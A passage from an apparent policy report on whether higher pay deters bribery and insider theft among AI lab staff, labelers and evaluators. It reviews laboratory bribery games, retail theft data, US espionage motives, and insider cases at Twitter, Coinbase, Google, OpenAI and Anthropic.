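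The typical bribes reported in these studies range from about $1 at a Ghanaian checkpoint to €3,000 in Italian procurement. A raise of a few hundred euros a month can plausibly compete with such sums, so the evidence on bribery is more relevant to labelers than to engineers with access to model weights. The attacks in Italy are more relevant to the engineers, because an employer that raises their pay may also need to protect them and their families better.

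## Controlled experiments on pay and dishonesty

Governments rarely raise pay without changing something else, and researchers almost never see the bribes. In an experiment, researchers can set pay and the risk of detection separately, assign people at random and record every bribe. This lets them test whether high pay deters bribery because people fear losing it or because they feel fairly treated, which is hard to tell from the evidence in Ghana or Hong Kong.

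### A bribery game

*Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption* (Abbink, 2002) used a typical design. One player acts as a firm and another as an official, and each earns 36 talers (an invented currency) in an honest round. The firm can offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, which the experimenter triples if the official accepts. The official then chooses between two options. The corrupt option gives the firm another 20 talers, costs the official 6 and takes 4 from each of 12 workers, who are doing a real task elsewhere in the laboratory. In total, the firm and official gain 14 talers from this option and the workers lose 48.

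An official can take a bribe without returning the favor. But the same two players meet for 30 rounds, so an official who cheats the firm may get no more offers. Each accepted bribe also has a 0.3% chance of being detected, in which case both players lose all their earnings and leave the game.

To test fairness alone, Abbink kept the officials' pay the same and varied the workers' pay. Corrupt choices harmed workers who earned 30 talers a round in one group and 90 in the other. If well-paid officials feel worse about hurting poorer people, the first group of officials should have been more honest. They chose the corrupt option 34% of the time, compared with 36% in the second group.

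This is weak evidence against the fairness explanation, because each group had only 12 pairs of players and the pairs behaved very differently. By a rough calculation from that variation, the results are compatible with a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction.

### Pay that an official can lose

*The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility* (van Veldhuizen, 2012) reports a similar game, played in Amsterdam, that varied the officials' own pay. Some officials earned the same as the briber and others earned more. Each time an official chose the corrupt option, a charity that the participants had helped to select lost €0.30. Detection again had a probability of 0.3% and cost players all their earnings except a €7 attendance fee.

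In the last 15 of the 25 rounds, when players understood the game, low-paid officials accepted 91% of bribes and high-paid officials accepted 38%. High-paid officials also made corrupt decisions less often, by 27 percentage points, though that difference was only marginally statistically significant.

The no-bribe condition cannot explain a gap this large. A low-paid official earned 943 points on average over the whole game, so a 0.3% chance of losing them meant an expected loss of about 2.8 points. For a high-paid official with 1,420 points, the expected loss was about 4.3. The average bribe was around 10 points, so someone who cared only about money would have accepted nearly every offer at either salary.

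Van Veldhuizen then ran the game with 42 new pairs and no detection at all.

| Chance of detection | Bribes accepted on low pay | Bribes accepted on high pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 91% | 38% | 53 points |
| None | 97% | 79% | 18 points |

The 18-point difference in the second row must come from something other than fear of losing pay, such as a sense of fairness. Adding a tiny risk of detection made high pay much more effective. Van Veldhuizen suggests that the risk signalled that taking bribes was wrong. High-paid officials told him afterwards that the charity's losses had mattered a lot to them, but only in the games with detection. But people may give such reasons to justify what they have already done. Low-paid officials accepted almost every bribe even with detection, so removing the risk could hardly have made them accept more.

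Van Veldhuizen found an effect where Abbink did not. He thinks this is because officials compare themselves with the person offering the bribe rather than with a third party. If so, a government evaluator on $150,000 might feel underpaid compared with the laboratory employee who offers the bribe. But van Veldhuizen's high-paid officials also had more money in absolute terms, and the experiment does not separate the effects of relative and absolute pay.

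Azfar and Nelson (2007), in *Transparency, wages, and the separation of powers*, built a larger game with voters, a chief executive and an attorney general who was supposed to expose corruption by the executive. Voters rarely re-elected executives they found to be corrupt, so exposure could cost an executive future pay. Raising government wages reduced corruption, and so did making corrupt gains harder to hide. According to van Veldhuizen, higher pay had this effect on executives but not on attorneys general. That matters for security staff, whose job is similar to the attorney general's. Azfar and Nelson also found that attorneys general worked harder to expose corruption when they were elected than when they were appointed.

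### Pay that is not at risk

The experiment most like data labeling took place in Burkina Faso. Armantier and Boly (2008), in *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, hired people through a recruitment firm to mark 20 exam papers, without telling them it was an experiment. Inside the eleventh paper, the graders found a banknote and a message that read "Please, find few mistakes in my exam paper". The paper contained 20 mistakes, and anything over 15 was a fail. Armantier and Boly repeated the exercise in a Montreal laboratory, where the graders knew they were in a study.

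Some graders received 40% more pay than others and kept the extra money whatever they did. In Burkina Faso, 48% of graders on ordinary pay took the bribe, compared with 37% of those on higher pay. In Montreal, the figures were 67% and 48%. With only 30 to 40 people in each group, neither gap is clear by itself. But Armantier and Boly found that pay had a significant effect after adjusting for characteristics such as age, religiousness and skill at marking.

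The raise in Burkina Faso was expensive for what it achieved. It cost 2,000 CFA francs per grader, twice the 1,000-franc bribe. At the observed rates, giving 100 graders the raise would cost about 18,000 francs for each of the 11 bribes it prevented.

But better-paid graders who did take the money were more likely to do what the briber asked. In Burkina Faso, half of the bribe-takers on ordinary pay still failed the paper, but only 27% of those on higher pay did. As a result, 24% of all graders on ordinary pay took the bribe and passed the paper, compared with 27% of those on higher pay. In Montreal, the figures were 27% and 29%. These small differences could easily be due to chance, and some graders may have passed the paper because they missed mistakes, but there is no sign that the raise protected the exam. In the published article, *A controlled field experiment on corruption* (2011),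 Armantier and Boly also call the effect of higher wages ambiguous.

They also tested monitoring by telling some graders that they would re-mark five of the 20 papers and impose a fine for inaccurate marks. This did not significantly change how many graders took the bribe. The bribed paper had only a one-in-four chance of being re-marked, and the fine for reporting 15 mistakes instead of 20 was 2,000 francs, so the expected fine was 500 francs, half the value of the bribe. A grader could also take the money and mark the paper accurately without risking a fine. Similarly, a laboratory that audits its labelers' answers might catch bad labels, but it would not catch somebody who has accepted money and not yet acted on it.

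Bribe-takers marked the remaining nine papers less accurately, perhaps because they preferred looking incompetent to looking corrupt. When they knew about the checks, however, they marked those papers better. Reviewers might therefore catch some bribed labelers by looking for sudden changes in accuracy, but a labeler who expects a review could hide by being careful everywhere else.

In *Wage Cuts, Social Distributional Preferences, and Political Corruption*, Barinas-Forero and Scartascini (2025) tested a pay cut on 300 students in Bogotá who acted as public administrators. Other players paid into a common fund, and the administrators decided how much of it to keep, with no risk of detection. After an unexpected 60% pay cut, they kept 77% of the fund, compared with 71% among administrators whose pay stayed the same. The experiment measured theft rather than bribery, but it shows that the pay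 cut increased dishonesty even though the risk of punishment did not change. The administrators also expected their colleagues to steal about 10% more after the cut, which could give them another excuse to steal.

By contrast, *A market for integrity*, a recent pre-registered experiment on bribery in education, found that higher salaries for teachers had little or no effect on bribery. Paying teachers for each student they attracted reduced it substantially, because students could leave a teacher who demanded bribes. Paying AI evaluators per customer would probably backfire, because their customers are the developers they test, and a developer that wanted a pass would choose the most lenient evaluator.

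These experiments suggest that higher pay can reduce dishonesty a little even when nobody can lose that pay, and more when there is some risk of detection. The evidence for the larger effect comes mainly from van Veldhuizen's 80 pairs, although it agrees with the data from Hong Kong, where higher pay worked only while officials expected enforcement.

### How small the bribes were

The average bribe in Van Veldhuizen's experiment was worth about ten euro cents, and the largest in Armantier and Boly's Montreal experiment was about C$8. A foreign state with $50 million to spend on model weights could offer an engineer millions of times as much. Most people can afford to refuse ten cents on principle, and high pay may make refusing easier, but nobody has tested whether well-paid people would refuse a bribe large enough to retire on.

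The difference between Armantier and Boly's results in two locations suggests that laboratories are a poor place to study how the size of a bribe affects acceptance. Doubling the bribe made no difference in Montreal, where 66% of graders accepted it, but raised acceptance from 48% to 69% in Burkina Faso. The bribes in Burkina Faso were worth less in Canadian dollars but more relative to local incomes, with the original bribe equal to about a thirtieth of the monthly minimum wage. Armantier and Boly suspect that the amounts, rather than the setting, may explain the difference.

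Student participants may be a smaller problem. *Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field* (Armantier and Boly, 2013) added a laboratory in a developing country and found that several effects were statistically indistinguishable across all three settings. But with groups this small, the study could have missed fairly large differences. The graders in Burkina Faso were temporary workers with no career to lose, so they are a better model for contractors than for AI laboratory employees.

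These games also could not properly test the threat of dismissal. A player who leaves after an hour loses a few euros, while a dismissed evaluator might lose years of salary and the chance of another job in the field. A premium of $200,000 a year could deter staff far more strongly than any payment an experimenter can afford. The games are therefore unreliable evidence about the effects of very high pay, as well as those of very large bribes.

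### Two call centres

Experiments in real workplaces avoid some of these difficulties, although they usually measure cheating rather than bribery. For *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (2016), Flory, Leibbrandt and List hired 81 people in Chicago to raise money for a charity by telephone. They called a list that mixed previous donors with strangers, who almost never gave. Callers could cheat by skipping the strangers and inventing the results of those calls, and could sabotage a colleague by leaving the worst numbers for the next shift. After the callers had gone home, the researchers checked their reports against the telephone records.

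The callers learned how they would be paid only when they arrived:

- $12 an hour, whatever they raised
- $8 an hour, or $16 for whichever of two callers raised more
- $16 an hour, or $24 for the winner, which the employer presented as an unexpected increase.

Competition for the bonus led to considerably more cheating and sabotage than the flat wage did. Raising the base pay reduced both, even though the winner's bonus stayed the same. The callers were hired for only one shift and had little reason to expect detection, so the threat of dismissal probably doesn't explain the reduction. Flory and colleagues think the callers behaved more honestly in return for the higher pay.

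A laboratory that pays red-teamers for beating their colleagues could create the same temptation, and a higher salary might reduce it. But the effect in the experiment came from a surprise that lasted two and a half hours. People who have earned $300,000 a year for three years may no longer think of their salary as a gift.

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied monitoring instead of pay. They studied telephone fundraisers who could claim donations that nobody had promised. When the employer checked fewer claims, some employees cheated much more, but many did not. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, those who did tended to think the employer unfair or uncaring. The experiment did not randomize these opinions, so dishonest people may simply think worse of their employers. If the link is causal, though, decent treatment partly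 replaces monitoring, and contractors who drop labelers without notice increase their own need for checks.

### Who wants the job

All of these experiments hold the workforce fixed, so they cannot show whom a higher salary would attract. Two studies of students' career preferences are relevant to this question, but they found opposite patterns.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked Indian university students to roll a die repeatedly in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but a very high total was unlikely to be luck. Students with suspiciously high totals were more likely to want a government job. The test seems to reflect conduct at work, because government nurses with suspiciously high totals were also more likely to be absent without a good reason.

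*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse in Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries. Students who cheated in a dice game were less likely to want public jobs. They cared more about money and preferred the better-paid private sector. The paper concludes that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates.

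The obvious explanation is that public jobs in India offer more chances to take bribes, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Both studies also rely on the jobs students said they wanted, not the ones they eventually took.

Government AI evaluators give up higher pay at a laboratory, so they seem closer to the Danish case, and a large rise in advertised pay might attract people who care mostly about money. That is a reason to be careful about using pay to recruit honest staff, but not to keep salaries low, because a government also needs people skilled enough to find a dangerous ability in a model. The laboratories already pay enough to attract applicants who care mostly about money, and neither study shows what a further rise would do.

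Better screening might matter more than pay. Before the pay cut in Bogotá, administrators whom an earlier test had classed as selfish kept 84% of the fund, while those classed as altruistic kept 61%. That difference is almost four times the effect of cutting pay by 60%. But Hanna and Wang found that choosing the most able applicants would leave average dishonesty unchanged. An employer also could not easily use the dice game to screen applicants, because anyone who knew its purpose would take care to report some low numbers.

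## Records of bribed, thieving and spying employees outside AI

Real employees have taken bribes thousands of times larger than those in these experiments. Researchers have collected data on theft in hundreds of shops and on more than 200 American spies. Courts and journalists have described a few corporate cases in detail.

### Wages and theft in convenience stores

Chen and Sandino (2012), in *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, asked whether convenience stores that pay well lose less to employee theft. They compared each store's wages with what competing stores paid similar employees, and measured theft by missing stock and cash. According to The Journalist's Resource, their data came from more than 250 stores and 31 chains.

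Stores with higher relative wages lost less. University of Illinois News Bureau's *Higher retail wages correlate with lower levels of employee theft* says that Chen and Sandino adjusted for differences in the stores' employees, monitoring and local economies. But nobody assigned the wages at random, and a well-run store might both pay more and watch its stock more closely. Missing stock also includes what customers steal, although customers can't take cash from the till as easily.

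The savings from reduced theft did not cover the cost of the higher pay. strategy+business' *Paying for Employee Honesty* puts them at almost 40% of the extra compensation, not counting side effects such as lower staff turnover.

Higher wages reduced theft more where several people worked together. In *Study*, a report on the research in the trade magazine JCK, Chen attributes this to norms among coworkers, who were less likely to steal together when they earned more than staff elsewhere. This resembles Olken's model, in which honest colleagues raise the chance of detection. A labeler who works alone at home may have no colleagues close enough to notice misconduct.

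Security Magazine reported that Chen also limited the conclusion to businesses that have similar monitoring and where the gains from stealing are not far larger than a possible wage premium. The conclusion might apply to a labeler who could sell a few task descriptions for $50, but it does not apply to an engineer who could sell model weights.

### Why Americans spied

Spies steal things worth far more than a shop's stock, and many had passed background checks. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences in that period. Researchers at PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security, used published sources to judge each person's motives and decide which was strongest.

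The table groups the spies by when they began spying. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States, and a grievance is usually resentment about treatment at work.

| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money was the only motive | 29% | 35% | 10% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
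| Money played any part | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| A grievance was the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |

Herbig's summary gives a much lower figure for money since 1990 (28%), but that is a share of all the motives counted, and many people had several. The third row gives the percentage of people in each period who had a financial motive.

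Money mattered most as a motive in the 1980s, when many young enlisted soldiers and sailors tried to sell secrets and usually failed. Herbig's recent cases include more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws. Such people often have other motives, so the later decline in money as a motive does not show that better pay made Americans more loyal. Classic espionage, which usually means passing classified information to a foreign government, fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78% after 1990.

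Money was the only motive for just seven of the 25 people who spied mainly for money after 1990. A pay rise might remove one reason to spy but leave another, such as anger at a supervisor or a wish to please a friend. It could also reduce a grievance about pay. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, was unhappy with his retirement terms and took home classified documents about naval technology. He later offered to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000.

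Some people who spied for money wanted status as well as income. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames began spying to pay off debts of about $50,000 and became a millionaire. He later said he had done it for the money "because of what it said about me". A high salary might not satisfy someone like him if colleagues were much richer.

A third of the 209 spies reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have prompted 8% of them to start. Herbig gives these figures only for the whole period, so they cannot show whether debt became more or less important. They also have no comparison group, and if a third of loyal employees had trouble with debt too, debt would not help to explain who became a spy. But the figures suggest that an employer should find out who is in financial difficulty before raising everyone's pay. Another 11%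 of the spies had a reputation for financial irresponsibility, which a higher salary might not fix.

Coercion was rare. It played some part for seven people who began spying before 1980 and for two in each of the later periods. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which had trapped relatives whom the Soviet bloc could threaten, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail over it less effective.

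### What spies earned, and when they began

Most spies made little or nothing. Of the 50 people since 1990 whose payments are known, 34 received no money, 13 received between $1,000 and $100,000, and three received more than that. Across all periods, the authorities caught about half of the unpaid spies before they could deliver anything. Another quarter acted out of conviction and did not ask for money.

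James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 reports for a Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008 for $800 to $1,500 each, or $24,000 to $45,000 in total. For much of that time he was deputy director of a military liaison office in Washington and held a Top Secret clearance. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Fondren's go-between, Tai Shen Kuo, also recruited Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Kuo gave him cash, took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and promised to make him a partner in a consulting firm. Bergersen pleaded guilty. A company that wanted a favourable safety report could similarly hint at a future job for a government evaluator, who might find that easier to accept than cash.

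Since 1990, 59% of spies have volunteered and 41% have been recruited. Family members or friends approached about four in ten of the recruits, and foreign intelligence services approached the rest. Rules that require staff to report suspicious strangers would therefore miss many future spies.

In theory, people have less to lose as they approach the end of a job, and two of Herbig's cases fit this. Charlton and Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, both put documents aside when they saw that they would lose their access. Orr retired after the Air Force withdrew his access in 2011. He sold data about the network that controls military satellites to an undercover FBI agent for $5,000. Both men pleaded guilty. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but an AI company could cheaply check what employees copied in the months before they leave.

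About half of the spies since 1990 were active for at least a year before the authorities stopped them. Surveillance and tips accounted for roughly three-fifths of the detections whose method is known. Coworkers could provide more tips, but many hesitate. In a 1994 survey, Americans were evenly split between reporting a colleague's security violation at once and first asking the colleague to stop. In later focus groups, people said they would report behaviour that was clearly serious and related to security.

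### Four companies

Companies have faced the same problem when outsiders wanted their data. Four well-known cases differ widely in legal standing. A jury convicted one former Twitter employee, and the man who tried to bribe a Tesla employee pleaded guilty. Many of the claims about the Coinbase and CrowdStrike cases are still allegations.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch in December 2014. He then repeatedly looked up private information about several accounts, including that of an influential critic of the Saudi government. The official sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in February 2015, and another $100,000 shortly after Abouammo left Twitter, with an apology for the delay.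 Abouammo later offered the watch for sale and valued it at $42,000.

Abouammo's lawyer conceded that he had broken company rules by failing to report the watch and $100,000 in cash, but called the gift "pocket change" by Saudi standards (Al-Monitor, 2022). In August 2022, a jury found him guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him of five counts of wire fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*). In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document during the investigation because prosecutors should have brought that charge in Seattle, where he made the false invoice, and not in California (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). The ruling did not concern whether he had taken bribes.

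Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who allegedly looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users, according to Courthouse News. He has not stood trial. He allegedly left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him and resigned by email on the way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*.

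The threat of losing a wage premium would have done little to deter either man. Abouammo moved to a job at Amazon in 2015, and the FBI did not question him until October 2018. If Twitter had dismissed him without telling anyone why, he could presumably have found similar work quickly. Alzabarah, if the allegations are true, gave up his job to avoid arrest.

The people who stole customer data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, were paid much less. They worked in customer support in Indore, India, for the outsourcing company TaskUs. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. Hackers bribed some of them for customers' details, then posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over their money. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated its cost at $180 million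 to $400 million.

Coinbase and TaskUs agree that outsiders recruited TaskUs staff, but the scale is in dispute. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a civil complaint in which customers' lawyers allege that the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of an account, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data, but it dismissed 226 people in Indore. The thefts came to light when someone caught an employee photographing her computer screen with a personal device, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase data breach linked to bribed Indian support staff at TaskUs*.

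CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, dismissed an insider in October 2025 for sharing pictures of a computer screen with outsiders. The Stack reported that hackers claimed to have offered the insider $25,000 for access to the company's network. The hackers said they had received authentication cookies, small files that can let someone into an account without a password, but that CrowdStrike had acted before they could use them. CrowdStrike said nobody had compromised its systems. It did not disclose whether the insider was an employee, a contractor or a partner, according to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*.

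In 2020, a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network so that accomplices could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee refused and told Tesla, which contacted the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021.

| Insider | Yearly pay | Bribe | What the insider delivered | How it came to light | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
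| Abouammo, Twitter | Unknown | $242,000, including the watch | Private data from several accounts | FBI investigation | Jury verdict, one count later overturned |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Unknown | Unknown | Data on more than 6,000 users | Twitter questioned his use of data | Charged but never tried |
| TaskUs agents, Coinbase | $6,000–$8,400 | $200 per photograph | Data on customers (more than 69,000 affected) | Someone saw an agent photographing her screen | Two thefts admitted by TaskUs, the rest alleged |
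| CrowdStrike insider | Unknown | $25,000 | Screenshots and, allegedly, cookies | Internal investigation | Dismissal confirmed, payment claimed by hackers |
| Tesla employee | Unknown | $1 million | Nothing | The employee reported the offer | Briber pleaded guilty |

### Bribes compared with pay

Only the Coinbase case has figures for both pay and bribes. A $200 bribe for one photograph was worth nine to twelve days' wages. The complaint alleges that one agent sometimes took 200 photographs a day. If the hackers had paid for every one, which seems doubtful, she would have earned $40,000 in a day, or at least four years' pay. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's Back Offices Become New Frontline in Global Cyber Threats* reports offers of up to $2,500 per insider, which is four or five months' pay.

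Doubling the pay of the 226 people TaskUs dismissed would have cost about $1.6 million a year, less than 1% of Coinbase's lowest estimate of its losses from the thefts. The raise would therefore have been worthwhile even if it had reduced the yearly chance of such a breach by only one percentage point.

If agents could have earned their old wage elsewhere, the raise would have given them a premium of about $7,200 a year. In the one-year model, where an agent who is caught loses the bribe, that premium deters a $2,500 bribe if the chance of detection is above about 26%. But an agent could have earned as much as the premium by selling 36 photographs at $200 each. Keeping personal phones out of the room would probably have cost less than the raise and stopped the photographs however much the hackers paid.

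TaskUs would also have paid for the raise while Coinbase received most of the benefit. AI laboratories that hire labelers through contractors face the same problem. A laboratory that wants its labelers paid more may have to require higher wages in the contract and check that the money reaches them.

Abouammo's $242,000 is close to one year's salary for an analyst who polices misuse at Anthropic, but a little more than two months of the company's average cost per employee. The $25,000 in the CrowdStrike case is about five weeks' salary at the bottom of the range for Anthropic's insider risk investigator. An AI company should not assume that only a bribe worth many years' pay could tempt its staff.

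Some of those who took money held senior or professional jobs. Fondren and Bergersen worked for the US military establishment, and Abouammo was a manager at a large technology company. Their exact salaries are unknown, so these cases cannot show at what level of pay, if any, people stop taking bribes. The Tesla employee turned down more money than any of them received, perhaps out of loyalty, fear of prison or doubt that the hackers would pay.

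### Why case records cannot show the effect of pay

Suppose outsiders approach 1,000 employees at a company that pays well and 1,000 at a company that pays badly. At the well-paying company, 20 people take bribes and investigators catch half of them. At the other, 100 people take bribes and investigators catch one in ten. Each company then has ten known cases, although bribery is five times as common at the one with low pay. If investigators caught everyone at the well-paying company, it would have twice as many known cases as the other and would seem more corrupt.

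To calculate the effect of pay, a researcher would need to know how many people at each salary were offered bribes and how many accepted. People who refuse usually leave no public trace. The Tesla employee's refusal became public because it led to an arrest. Successful bribe-takers leave no trace either, and companies may deal privately with those they catch. The CrowdStrike case became public after hackers posted the insider's screenshots on Telegram, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*.

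Pay may also affect who gets caught. Herbig found that 21% of the spies showed unexplained wealth while spying. A support agent on $600 a month who buys a new car attracts attention, but an engineer with $5 million in shares could spend a $200,000 bribe without surprising anyone. Known cases may therefore include too few highly paid people. But bribers look for people with valuable access, who often have high salaries, so well-paid staff may receive more offers.

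The motives in these records are uncertain too. Spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest, and for some of them, their own account is the only evidence of motive. The authorities may also conceal or change the story of how they caught someone, to protect their methods.

Chen and Sandino partly avoided this problem by measuring missing stock and cash, which includes thefts by people who were never caught. AI companies have no equivalent measure, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company could instead send fake bribe offers to randomly chosen employees at different pay levels and count how many accept, refuse or report them. The test would need many employees to give a clear answer, and those who learned of it might trust the company less.

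## Incidents and safeguards at AI companies

AI companies have had their own insider cases. A jury convicted the engineer Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google, and prosecutors accuse another engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of secretly recording meetings at OpenAI. Neither engineer is known to have evaluated or guarded models, but both had access to secrets and presumably earned far more than most people, so their cases are relevant to what high pay can prevent. Anthropic has reported different problems among the contractors who help train its models.

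### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the original charges, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over almost a year, starting in May 2022.

Ding allegedly stood to gain a better career, and the Department of Justice mentioned no cash bribe. About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer. He then spent almost five months in China, where potential investors allegedly heard that he owned 20% of the company. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own AI company. One of its documents described Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need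 to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August, a federal judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and reports that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

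A stake in a start-up can easily be worth more than the largest bribe a wage premium would deter. The imaginary evaluator's premium of $200,000 a year deterred bribes of up to $1 million at a detection probability of 0.5. A 20% stake is worth more than that once the company's value exceeds $5 million. Most start-ups fail, so a cautious engineer would value the stake at less than its paper value, but an ambitious one might value it at more.

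Dismissal was also a weak threat because Ding was about to leave. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). As in Herbig's cases of engineers who set documents aside before losing their access, the employer had little future pay left to take away. Criminal punishment was a more serious threat, since each of the four original charges carried up to ten years in prison.

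Detection was slow. Prosecutors alleged that Ding got around Google's software for spotting leaks, and that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023 while Ding was in China. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the first alleged upload. A larger salary would have given him more to lose if he were caught, but he may have thought that unlikely.

In October 2026, the US government found another way to reduce the gains from the theft when it imposed sanctions on Ding's company, an investment firm that backs Chinese start-ups, and three related entities. China Money Network reports that the sanctions stop Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions resemble confiscating a bribe, but they will probably matter little to a company that can raise all its money in China.

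### The recorder at OpenAI

The Department of Justice outlines the allegations against Alfozan, who has not been convicted, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it.

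Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. US Attorney Craig Missakian called the protection of American technology a matter of national security, but the complaint does not accuse Alfozan of spying, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

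OpenAI dismissed him. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Prosecutors have not settled on a motive, but they wrote in an October filing that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture. EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026) reports that their memo did not accuse Saudi officials of directing the recording or receiving its contents. Press accounts of the filings mention job offers to Alfozan and plane tickets for his family, but no payment for recordings.

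Prosecutors said that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country after his arrest. Defence lawyers replied that the official was Alfozan's brother-in-law and had used his own money. They also said that the family had booked an earlier trip to Saudi Arabia two weeks before the alleged installation.

On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked a judge to send him back to jail. They now say investigators found dozens of recordings and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail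 Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one recording allegedly captured representatives of a foreign government. A hearing on the request was due on 3 December.

If the allegations are true, good pay did not prevent this breach. Prosecutors said the former OpenAI worker had received "significant compensation" over ten years in the technology industry (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). His lawyer said that about $1 million in an American investment account was almost everything he had. He was therefore well off, but another million dollars would still have made a difference to him.

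He also had unvested shares to lose. According to prosecutors, he told the member of the royal family that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Unvested shares are supposed to deter misconduct because an employee who is caught can lose them, but in this case they may only have kept him from leaving. We can't tell from this case what he would have done on lower pay. He might have left for Saudi Arabia sooner or taken greater risks.

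The argument over bail showed that a bond of any kind deters less if an outsider might repay it. Alfozan's lawyers said the Saudi consulate had offered to cover whatever sum the court set, and Judge Tse initially refused bail partly because the Saudi government might repay him if he fled. The offer came after the arrest and concerned only his bail, but an outsider could make a similar promise to an employee in advance. If A = 5 and the wage premium is $200,000 a year, dismissal costs the employee $1 million. At a detection probability of 0.5, a promise to cover that loss costs the outsider $500,000 on average. That is half the bribe the outsider would otherwise have to pay, because the promised money is due only if the employee is caught. Such a promise would be believable from a government but not from most criminals.

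A camera in the conference room might have been an inexpensive way for OpenAI to improve its chances of detection. ABC News reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was planted, and that the company added one after finding the device. According to the FBI, the new camera then filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. OpenAI found this recorder within days, but if prosecutors are right about the other recordings, it had missed earlier ones.

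### Anthropic's contractors

Anthropic's contractors pose a different problem, because the company knew little about many of them. In August 2026, it published a Risk Report on the dangers its models might pose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that roughly 50,000 people used its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. People on these platforms converse with models and rate their answers, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

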